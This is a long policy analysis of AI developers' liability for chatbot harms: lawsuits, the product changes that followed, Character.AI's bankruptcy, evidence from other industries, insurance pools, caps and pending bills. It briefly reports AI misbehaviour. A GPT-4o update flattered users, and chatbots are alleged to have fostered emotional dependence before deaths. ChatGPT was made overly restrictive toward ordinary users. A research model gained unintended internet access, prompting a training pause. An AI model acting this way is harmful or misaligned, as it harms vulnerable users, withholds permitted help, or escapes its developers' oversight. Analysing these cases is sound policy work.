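OpenAI's reported insurance cover is too small to weaken its shareholders' incentive to be careful by much, or to give insurers much reason to inspect the company closely. Insurers could have more influence on the businesses that use AI models, but CSIS argues that they are regulating AI mainly by withdrawing cover instead of setting standards. If a clinic's policy excludes AI, the clinic has a stronger reason to check its chatbot's answers, because it must pay for any injury itself, but it also loses an insurer that might have told it how to check them. Like the developer facing a $1 trillion catastrophe, a clinic with only $500,000 cannot lose more than it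 has, so a $2 million award costs it no more than a $500,000 one.

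## What have AI developers changed after being sued, and what does other industries' experience show?

On the day Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, the company announced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued it. Both developers later made larger changes, but they also faced hostile news coverage, new laws and state investigations, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of damages contributed. Economists have measured the effect of liability more directly in older industries by comparing behaviour before and after the law changed.

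### Suits and product changes by date

| Date of change | Change | Nearest suit | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | Garcia's, the same day | News coverage of her son's death |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o flatter users | None over flattery | Users' complaints |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines', in August | A warning from more than 40 attorneys general |
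| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Several, starting with Garcia's | A federal inquiry, news reports, a new California law |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Twelve cases, coordinated ten days earlier | Few remaining users |
| May 2026 | OpenAI announces better detection of danger across conversations | The first Tumbler Ridge suits, in April | Publicity about the shooting |
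| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's, in June | Meta's trial over teenagers |

The parental controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects acute distress. OpenAI also automatically places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot reminds teenagers to take breaks and should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Plaintiffs blame deaths on several of the behaviours the chatbot is now meant to avoid, but the announcement presents the product mainly as a study aid and does not mention the lawsuits.

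### How much did the suits contribute?

OpenAI had begun some of this work before the Raines sued. On 4 August 2025, three weeks before the suit, it admitted that its model "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT protections after Florida teen's suicide*. On the day of the suit, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had planned to describe its safeguards later, but that recent cases had made it important to share more now. A week later, it wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had started building tools for families earlier that year.

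If that account is accurate, the suit and its publicity did more to speed up the announcement than to prompt the work. Outsiders cannot check the account, and a defendant has an obvious reason to say it was already improving its product. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) argued that technology executives may have the tools to prevent harm but lack the will.

Customers pushed OpenAI in both directions over GPT-4o. The company withdrew the flattering update within days because users complained, before anyone had sued over flattery. When it replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, other users protested that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It finally removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The coordination of twelve cases ten days earlier may have influenced the timing, but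 OpenAI had little to lose by retiring an old model with so few users.

Character.AI said it ended open-ended chats with minors because of news reports and questions from regulators, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Minors made up about 10% of its 20 million users, the same article reported. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was then investigating seven companies over chatbots' effects on children. California's governor had signed the state's companion chatbot law two weeks before.

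Garcia's suit probably still contributed, because it helped bring in regulators. Several states began investigating Character.AI after her suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A suit can therefore change a product even if the defendant isn't very worried about damages.

Developers have also made similar changes without an injury suit over their chatbots. In April 2025 Instagram blocked minors from its platform for user-made chatbots within days of a Wall Street Journal investigation. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* appeared the same day as the block, following the outlet's report on fake therapists on the platform. In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent formal questions to four companion chatbot companies. Character.AI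 then introduced age checks for Australian users, Chai put its companions behind a subscription, and Chub AI left the country.

A good test of whether lawsuits change developers' behavior would compare developers that were sued with similar ones that were not. There are too few developers for that, and the same news stories and laws affected nearly all of them. Damages are unlikely to be OpenAI's main motive for change, because the sums at stake so far are small. *Can a Class Action Lawsuit Force Big AI to Make Chatbots Safer?* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) called individual suits a nuisance to AI companies, "but not a strong motivator for reform". In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI likewise promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation".

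The changes now help OpenAI in court. When eight states sued in October 2026, OpenAI responded that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Developers therefore have a reason to add safeguards that a judge or jury can easily understand, whether or not those safeguards prevent the most injuries.

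### Did the changes work?

OpenAI has published the most detailed measurements. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that broke the company's own mental health rules by 65% to 80% in real use. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model followed the rules in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. Failures therefore fell from 23% to 9%, or by about 60%.

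Clinicians saw a smaller improvement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o. They agreed on which responses were undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

These figures measure the model's answers, not what happened to users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users discuss explicit suicidal plans or intentions each week, which is about a million people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users. Better answers could help many of them. But no published study appears to compare injuries or deaths among users before and after the changes.

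In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses rose by 39% in tests of suicide and self-harm spread over several conversations, and by 52% in tests of harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

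Age limits work only if the company knows who is a child. Futurism found that accounts registered to teenagers could no longer reach certain Character.AI chatbots, but its *Waking Up the Moderators* pointed out that children could claim to be adults. ChatGPT for Teens estimates age instead of relying only on what users say, though TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that age prediction has limits too. Independent research also started late, as *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether chatbots recognise children and act on it, and reported that no earlier study was known.

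### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs, potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. It is the first well-known chatbot developer to fail while facing injury suits, though lawsuits were not the main cause. According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler 2026), the company said legal costs had contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them.

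The company's accounts support this. It spent $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026.

Character.AI's bankruptcy put its safeguards in doubt. Forty attorneys general told the court that the limit on minors was voluntary, so a buyer could remove it. They also objected that it missed children the company had mistaken for adults and did not cover a feature called Stories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states had tried and failed to agree on binding terms before the filing. They then listed nine conditions for a sale, but none appeared in the standard contract offered to bidders, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys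 general's user data conditions* (2026).

On 2 December Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won its app with a bid worth more than $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for other rights. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the new owner is committed to upholding safety standards. The states can still press for binding terms at a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A safeguard that a company adopts under pressure may not outlast the company unless a court order or a law binds the buyer to it.

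### Precautions against larger harms

AI developers' changes so far mostly address harms they have already been sued over. Their most costly precautions against rarer and larger harms in autumn 2026 were pauses and delays in training, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave liability as its reason.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it now runs this training without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developer intends). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei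 said no incident had prompted the delay.

Companies have good reason not to mention lawsuits in such statements, since plaintiffs could quote them. But the timing and length of the delays don't suggest that liability played a large unstated role either. OpenAI's pause ended more than six weeks before California sued over the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic faces far fewer injury claims than OpenAI but chose the longer delay. Even that delay may achieve little, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

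Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if it needed more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, EconoTimes reported. It also warned that a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of trust, but did not say which risks were greater. If a delay cost Anthropic 1% of its annualized revenue, or $680 million, liability alone would justify the delay only if it cut expected damages by more than that. The chatbot suits give Anthropic little reason to expect such a saving, so it would have to come from lowering the risk of a much larger accident.

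The eight states that sued OpenAI in October have asked for a court order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Such an order would not depend on how much OpenAI could pay in damages. But a judge would have to decide what counts as ensuring alignment, and researchers do not yet know how to ensure it reliably.

### What happened in other industries

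Medical implants provide the clearest evidence that liability can drive useful suppliers away. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down in patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which won nearly all the cases, but only after years of expensive litigation. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

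In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after these suits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patents on implant materials did not fall significantly, because suppliers had many other customers. In 1998, Congress gave these suppliers broad protection from such suits.

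Moderate liability can increase research spending. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using insurance data to measure what liability cost them. At the average level of liability, companies spent about 15% more on research relative to sales than they would have without it. At very high levels, liability reduced research spending. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with companies trying to avoid design claims. But risky industries differ from safe ones in many ways besides liability, and the study did not measure whether the research prevented injuries.

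Reducing manufacturers' liability appears to have made flying small planes safer. In 1994 Congress ended most manufacturer liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Because planes crossed that age limit at different times, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used it as a natural experiment in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). They found that the end of liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 14%. Owners who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired some old planes.

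Manufacturers could hardly redesign a plane they had sold 18 years earlier, so this result mainly reflects how owners behaved. It does not show what would happen if a manufacturer escaped liability for a new design.

Doctors respond differently to different changes in malpractice law. *First Do No Harm?* (2008), by Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod, compared US births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their malpractice laws with births in states that did not. Caps on damages for pain and suffering increased complications of labour and the use of procedures such as caesarean sections. Limits on joint and several liability reduced both.

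Politicians promoted both reforms as relief for defendants, but the reforms affect a careless doctor in opposite ways. A cap lowers what the doctor can be made to pay. When each defendant must pay its own share, a careless doctor can no longer rely on the hospital to cover most of the award. Doctors therefore seem to have taken more care when they stood to pay more for their own mistakes.

Publicity can change products too. In late 2009, news reports revealed that CT scanners had given hundreds of American patients too much radiation. Galasso and Luo found in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) that companies then developed more technology to reduce radiation doses, relative to what happened with comparable devices. They attributed this mainly to buyers' fear of radiation, though patients also sued. News coverage and lawsuits also arrived together in the case of the chatbot changes.

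### Why the results differ

Some of the studies use patents and research budgets to measure how much companies invent, while others use accident and birth records to measure whether people get hurt. Patents could fall along with injuries if the products that were never developed would have been dangerous.

The results also depend on who can prevent the harm. A doctor decides how to deliver a baby, and the owner of an old plane decides whether to fly it at night. DuPont could do little about the design of Vitek's implant except refuse to supply the material. DuPont also earned so little from implants that even a small chance of being sued made the business unattractive. The typical manufacturer in Viscusi and Moore's study, by contrast, had a profitable product worth making safer.

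An AI developer that runs its own chatbot is more like the doctor, because it can change the design at any time. The publisher of a free open-weight model is closer to DuPont. If hospital patients could easily sue the publisher, it might forbid medical use instead of making the model safer. The aircraft result applies best to businesses that could check an AI system's work but might not bother if the developer paid for every mistake. It is a poor guide to cases involving a distressed 14-year-old, who can't be expected to take precautions against a chatbot.

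### Unwanted effects

OpenAI has already been overcautious in some ways. In October 2025 Altman acknowledged that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns, and that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without such problems. He did not say how much of this was due to lawsuits. Adults can also be placed in the teenage version by mistake and must then verify their age to leave it, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). But safety measures do not have to make ChatGPT overcautious. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries in everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them.

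There is better evidence on the effects of excessive caution in medicine. Patients on active military duty generally cannot sue over their care in US military hospitals, but family members treated there can. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, uses this difference to estimate that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the care doctors gave to protect themselves from lawsuits therefore seems to have had little medical value. Having chatbots refuse ordinary health questions might be similarly wasteful, but no comparable study of AI appears to exist.

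Companies have withdrawn useful products because of lawsuits. In 1983 Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin, a drug for pregnancy sickness, citing the cost of defending claims that it caused birth defects. Large studies found no such link, and the same combination of ingredients returned to the American market in 2013. American deliveries of small aircraft fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed liability, but recession, fuel prices and the supply of durable second-hand planes also reduced demand.

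Withdrawing a chatbot may send its users to a worse one. The law firm CMS reports that after Character.AI barred minors, smaller developers set up services for the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media. CMS describes such services as generally far less safe. They are also cheap to start, and their developers may have little money for a plaintiff to win. Meetali Jain, a plaintiffs' lawyer, told Fortune at the time that suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot might itself harm them. Nobody appears to have measured how many teenagers either problem affected.

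The fear that companies will stop looking for dangers has some support. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported allegations by current and former Meta employees that the company's lawyers had blocked or edited research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. OpenAI, by contrast, published estimates of how common suicidal conversations are two months after the Raines sued, and has since added tests of its teenage safeguards to its public model reports. Published research may still give a misleading picture of what a company investigates in private.

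An organisation can be open about its mistakes without facing more claims. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits. Other changes in Michigan may explain part of the fall. A developer that documents a fault affecting millions of users also takes a larger risk than a hospital that apologises to one patient.

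## Which rules could limit a financial shock, and what would they do to safety?

A law can limit a financial shock by capping what AI developers owe or by making others share the bill. Either approach leaves a careless developer with less to lose. Congress has already made this trade for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and terrorist attacks:

| Scheme | Who pays | Limit | What still encourages care |
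|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | The operator's insurers, then the operators of all large reactors | About $16.3 billion per accident | Risk of losing the plant, and a regulator that can close it |
| Vaccine injuries | Vaccine buyers, through a tax on each dose | $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death, plus care costs and lost earnings | Government testing and approval |
| Terrorism | Insurers, then the government, which can recover money from policyholders | $100 billion a year | Insurers' share of the losses |

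### A shared pool for nuclear accidents

In the 1950s private insurers would not sell enough cover for electric companies to risk building reactors. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it renewed in 2024 for another 40 years. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's roughly 95 large reactors must pay up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. The law caps liability at the total of these two layers, about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to decide on compensation for damage above the cap but has set no money aside for it.

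In return, victims do not have to prove carelessness after a serious accident, because operators must give up most of their defences. The same cover pays claims against anyone who is legally responsible, including the reactor's suppliers.

Operators have never had to pay into the shared layer. Insurers paid about $70 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American power plant. But the operator of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since 2011, roughly four times the American limit.

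According to CSIS, the July report from the AI insurer AIUC outlined an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance per developer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe up to $4 billion. The pool could pay victims well even if a developer failed. In the earlier bankruptcy example, the injured people would receive their full $10 billion in claims instead of 20 cents on the dollar.

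Nuclear operators can share a loss more easily than AI developers could, because there are many reactors but few leading AI developers. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each. They would owe this money just as investors were losing confidence in AI, so the pool could spread a shock from one developer to the rest. Letting them pay in yearly instalments would reduce this danger.

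A regulator licenses every nuclear reactor, while anyone can publish an open-weight model without joining a pool. The nuclear scheme also covers one large accident at a time, so it would be a poor fit for thousands of separate injuries from several years of chatbot conversations.

### A fund for vaccine injuries

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine over brain damage they blamed on it. Several companies stopped making the vaccine, and prices rose sharply. In 1986 Congress created a no-fault fund, paid for by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. It has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988.

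A person injured by a vaccine must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer, but does not have to prove that the vaccine was defective. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the federal court that hears the claims presumes that the vaccine caused it. Claimants can reject the award and sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the law bars design defect claims against vaccine manufacturers, the type of claim that most chatbot plaintiffs bring against AI developers.

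A similar fund for AI could charge developers for each user. A levy of $1 a year on each of ChatGPT's 67.7 million weekly American users would raise about $68 million a year, enough for 68 awards of $1 million. Paying the earlier stress test's 10,000 claims over three years would require a levy of about $49 per user per year.

Causation would be hard to settle under such a fund. Medical research can link a particular injury to a vaccine given days earlier, but many ChatGPT users who die by suicide would have done so whatever it wrote. If the fund presumed causation, it would pay thousands of families whom the chatbot had not harmed. If it required proof, families would face the same dispute they now face in court. A fund would work much better for overdoses that follow specific advice from a chatbot.

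The vaccine tax is also the same for a safe vaccine as for a riskier one. That matters less for vaccines because regulators must approve them before sale. No American agency approves chatbots before release, so a flat levy combined with a ban on design claims would remove one of the few pressures on developers to fix a harmful feature that users enjoy.

### A backstop for terrorism losses

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer this cover and the government to share the largest losses. An insurer pays losses up to 20% of the premiums it earned on the relevant policies in the previous year. Above that, it pays 20% and the government pays 80%. The government contributes only if the industry's losses exceed $200 million, and can later recover money through a surcharge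 on policies. The 2019 renewal runs to the end of 2027.

A similar backstop could prevent the insurer failures described earlier. In that example, an insurer with $3 billion of capital owed $5 billion to 1,000 customers because of a faulty model. If its relevant premiums were $2 billion, it would pay the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $4.6 billion, or $1.32 billion in all, and survive. The government would pay the other $3.68 billion.

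This would mainly help businesses that use AI models, because OpenAI's insurers already limit their losses by selling it little cover. It would also weaken safety more than the terrorism programme does, because a developer decides how thoroughly to test its model, while an office owner can do little about terrorists. As CSIS notes, the AIUC report warned that the terrorism programme works in practice as a subsidy and cited evidence that it makes policyholders less careful.

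Congress would also have to define which failures count. The drug maker Merck and its insurers fought over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, and did not settle the roughly $1.4 billion dispute until January 2024. A vague definition of an AI catastrophe could delay payments to insurers for just as long, when they would need the money quickly.

### What a cap does to the incentive for care

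Supporters of a cap argue that investors and insurers can tolerate a large loss if they know its size. A cap could therefore stop a frightening court ruling from cutting off a developer's funding, which is the second step in the chain that could carry a loss to data centre lenders. It might also persuade insurers to sell more cover and keep useful products on the market, as the 1998 law was meant to do for suppliers of implant materials.

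Opponents answer that a cap subsidises dangerous products, because the developer keeps the profits while other people bear the losses above the limit. In a $1 trillion catastrophe, a cap of $20.5 billion would leave victims with about 2% of their losses. Without the cap, a developer with $100 billion could pay them 10%. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the nuclear cap was worth less than 1% of the cost of nuclear power. That estimate depended on decades of engineering studies of reactor accidents, and nobody has comparable data for AI.

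The table below shows how much a developer would save each year by cutting the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. It assumes that the developer has $100 billion to lose and that five developers share the pool described above, with $500 million of private cover and $20 billion of shared money. The developer bears the first $500 million itself, directly or through its premiums.

| Rule | Saving if the accident costs $20 billion | Saving if it costs $1 trillion |
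|---|---|---|
| No cap | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Developer pays everything up to a $20.5 billion cap | $200 million | $205 million |
| Five developers share the pool equally | $44 million | $45 million |
| Pool charges each developer for its own risk | $200 million | $205 million |

Suppose the precaution against the $20 billion accident costs $150 million a year. The developer would take it under every rule except the equal pool, where the other four developers would receive most of the benefit. Basing premiums on risk would restore the incentive to take the precaution, as it does in ordinary insurance.

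The pool could set such premiums only if its inspectors had access to each developer's internal operations. Members would have some reason to grant that access, since each could owe billions for a competitor's mistake. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Fear of stricter regulation probably mattered as much as their own shared pool, but both gave operators a reason to worry about the worst-run plant.

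None of the rules gives the developer enough incentive to spend $5 billion a year on the precaution against the $1 trillion catastrophe described earlier. A cap weakens the incentive further, but it is too weak even without one, so a regulator would have to require the precaution.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to carry insurance without capping what they owe. Massachusetts did this for drivers in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. The requirement has the most effect on companies with few assets. If a start-up with $200 million of assets had to buy $500 million of cover, priced accurately for its risk, the premium would reflect losses it would otherwise ignore.

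*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, concludes that compulsory insurance would still give thinly funded developers better incentives. It acknowledges that insurance would not solve the problems of losses too large for any developer to pay, shocks that hit many policyholders at once, or sudden changes in the law. It also discusses how claimants, courts and legislatures might behave differently once they know an insurer will pay. For example, juries might award more, which would raise insurers' total payouts.

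Lawmakers would find it hard to choose how much insurance to require. If the law demanded $5 billion of cover and insurers offered only $300 million, insurers would in effect decide which developers could operate. A low requirement would change little at OpenAI or Google. Nuclear insurers dealt with a similar shortage of cover by forming a joint pool, and AI insurers could do the same.

Researchers disagree about whether insurers would make AI developers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff are pessimistic. A post for LawAI, a legal research institute, responds that insurers could make developers safer, but calls for government intervention to help them do it. Wolff, writing in Tufts Now, accepts that rules requiring better disclosure of AI incidents could let insurers price and manage a wider range of risks.

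### Allen's plan for an insurance market

In the September 2026 CSIS report, Gregory Allen makes four recommendations that address this lack of information and capacity:

1. Build a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine incidents anonymously in return for some legal protection, as pilots have done since 1976, and a law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
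2. Bring federal officials and state insurance commissioners together before AI exclusions become standard. They would recommend how broad the exclusions should be, map what businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
3. Prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that would pay only after developers and their industry had paid.
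4. License independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against safety standards.

The second recommendation addresses a real risk for defendants. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of social media addiction claims alleging negligent design. Chatbot developers face similar allegations. Businesses whose policies don't mention AI may find out only in court whether they are covered.

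Allen puts the database first because the other recommendations need its data. The case for it is strong, since even Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard incident reports. The backstop is harder to justify. Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated. Allen replies that an unused backstop would cost nothing, but developers who expected the government to cover their worst losses might take more risks long before it paid anything.

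The fourth recommendation deserves extra scrutiny because the nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of these verification organisations, funded the report. Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008. Allen points out that states would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier that depends on fees would still have a reason to please its clients.

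### The bills

None of the federal bills described here appears to have become law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that AI legislation had largely stalled. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could veto their bills.

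Several proposals would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law, settling one of the main questions in the chatbot cases. Another bill, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act to help third parties sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described her proposal as draft legislation. Such a law might help people in the position of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs.

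Other proposals would limit liability. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill covering AI tools used by professionals such as doctors. It would protect developers from some civil suits if they published their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). A patient hurt by a clinic's AI system might then be able to sue only the clinic, whose insurance might exclude AI.

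Illinois's SB 3444 would exempt developers that meet certain conditions from liability for mass deaths, billion-dollar destruction or crimes that a model commits on its own, according to Kyrylenko (2026). Perversely, a developer that met the conditions could owe $900 million for a $900 million accident but nothing for a $2 billion one. The bill does not appear to have passed. A separate Illinois law, signed in July, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and obtain outside audits, but attaches no legal consequence to the audit results.

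States are also considering legal rewards for verified systems, according to CSIS:

- Connecticut enacted a voluntary pilot in June 2026. From July 2027 it will license up to five verifiers, whose findings will count as evidence in lawsuits.
- Ohio's HB 628 would presume that a verified developer is not liable for the type of harm checked. A plaintiff could overcome this only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or of lying to the verifier or hiding risks. The bill was still in committee in early August.
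- California's SB 813 would protect developers of certified systems from some liability. CSIS treated its fate as undecided in September.

Ohio's proposal would protect a developer that passed its check and was then merely careless. Weil, Arnold and Bullock warn in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that such safe harbours are "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large AI's risks are or has reliable ways to reduce them. Connecticut's approach is safer, because a jury can still find that the verifier missed something.

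Congress could also override state laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The suspension covers laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, so ordinary product liability law would probably survive. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. If that duty replaced state negligence law instead of adding to it, the wording of the duty could decide thousands of claims.

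The European Union has abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive, and Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision. The revised Product Liability Directive is unaffected.

### What the government and developers want

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that Congress should not give AI companies "a blank check on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He called developers' liability the best way to guarantee safety. Six days later, he told CNBC that the government would not relieve developers of responsibility for an extinction-level event (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). But liability works worst for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

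Bessent also said the companies were asking for a liability waiver in return for slowing down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had urged developers to slow how fast they improve their models. According to Bracken, Amodei's plan asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. That sounds like relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, rather than protection from injury claims. Members of an industry pool might need similar permission to discuss one another's safety failures.

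OpenAI has come closer to asking for what Bessent described by backing an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms caused by AI. Its leaders published an essay on 30 November that calls for shared limits on AI capabilities but does not specify a government role or means of enforcement, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a different position the same day. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each developer, limits on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of progress. Parekh reports that under this plan a government agency could block a training run, and that regulation would work alongside product liability, so obeying the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. States could go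 further than federal law in most areas.

Amodei's combination would avoid the main weakness of relying on liability, because a regulator can stop a dangerous model whether or not its developer could pay for the damage. The evaluators could also give insurers the information they need to price risk. But the plan, as Parekh describes it, would do little to limit the cost of lawsuits over models already in use. A developer that followed every rule could still face a judgment larger than its investors would fund.
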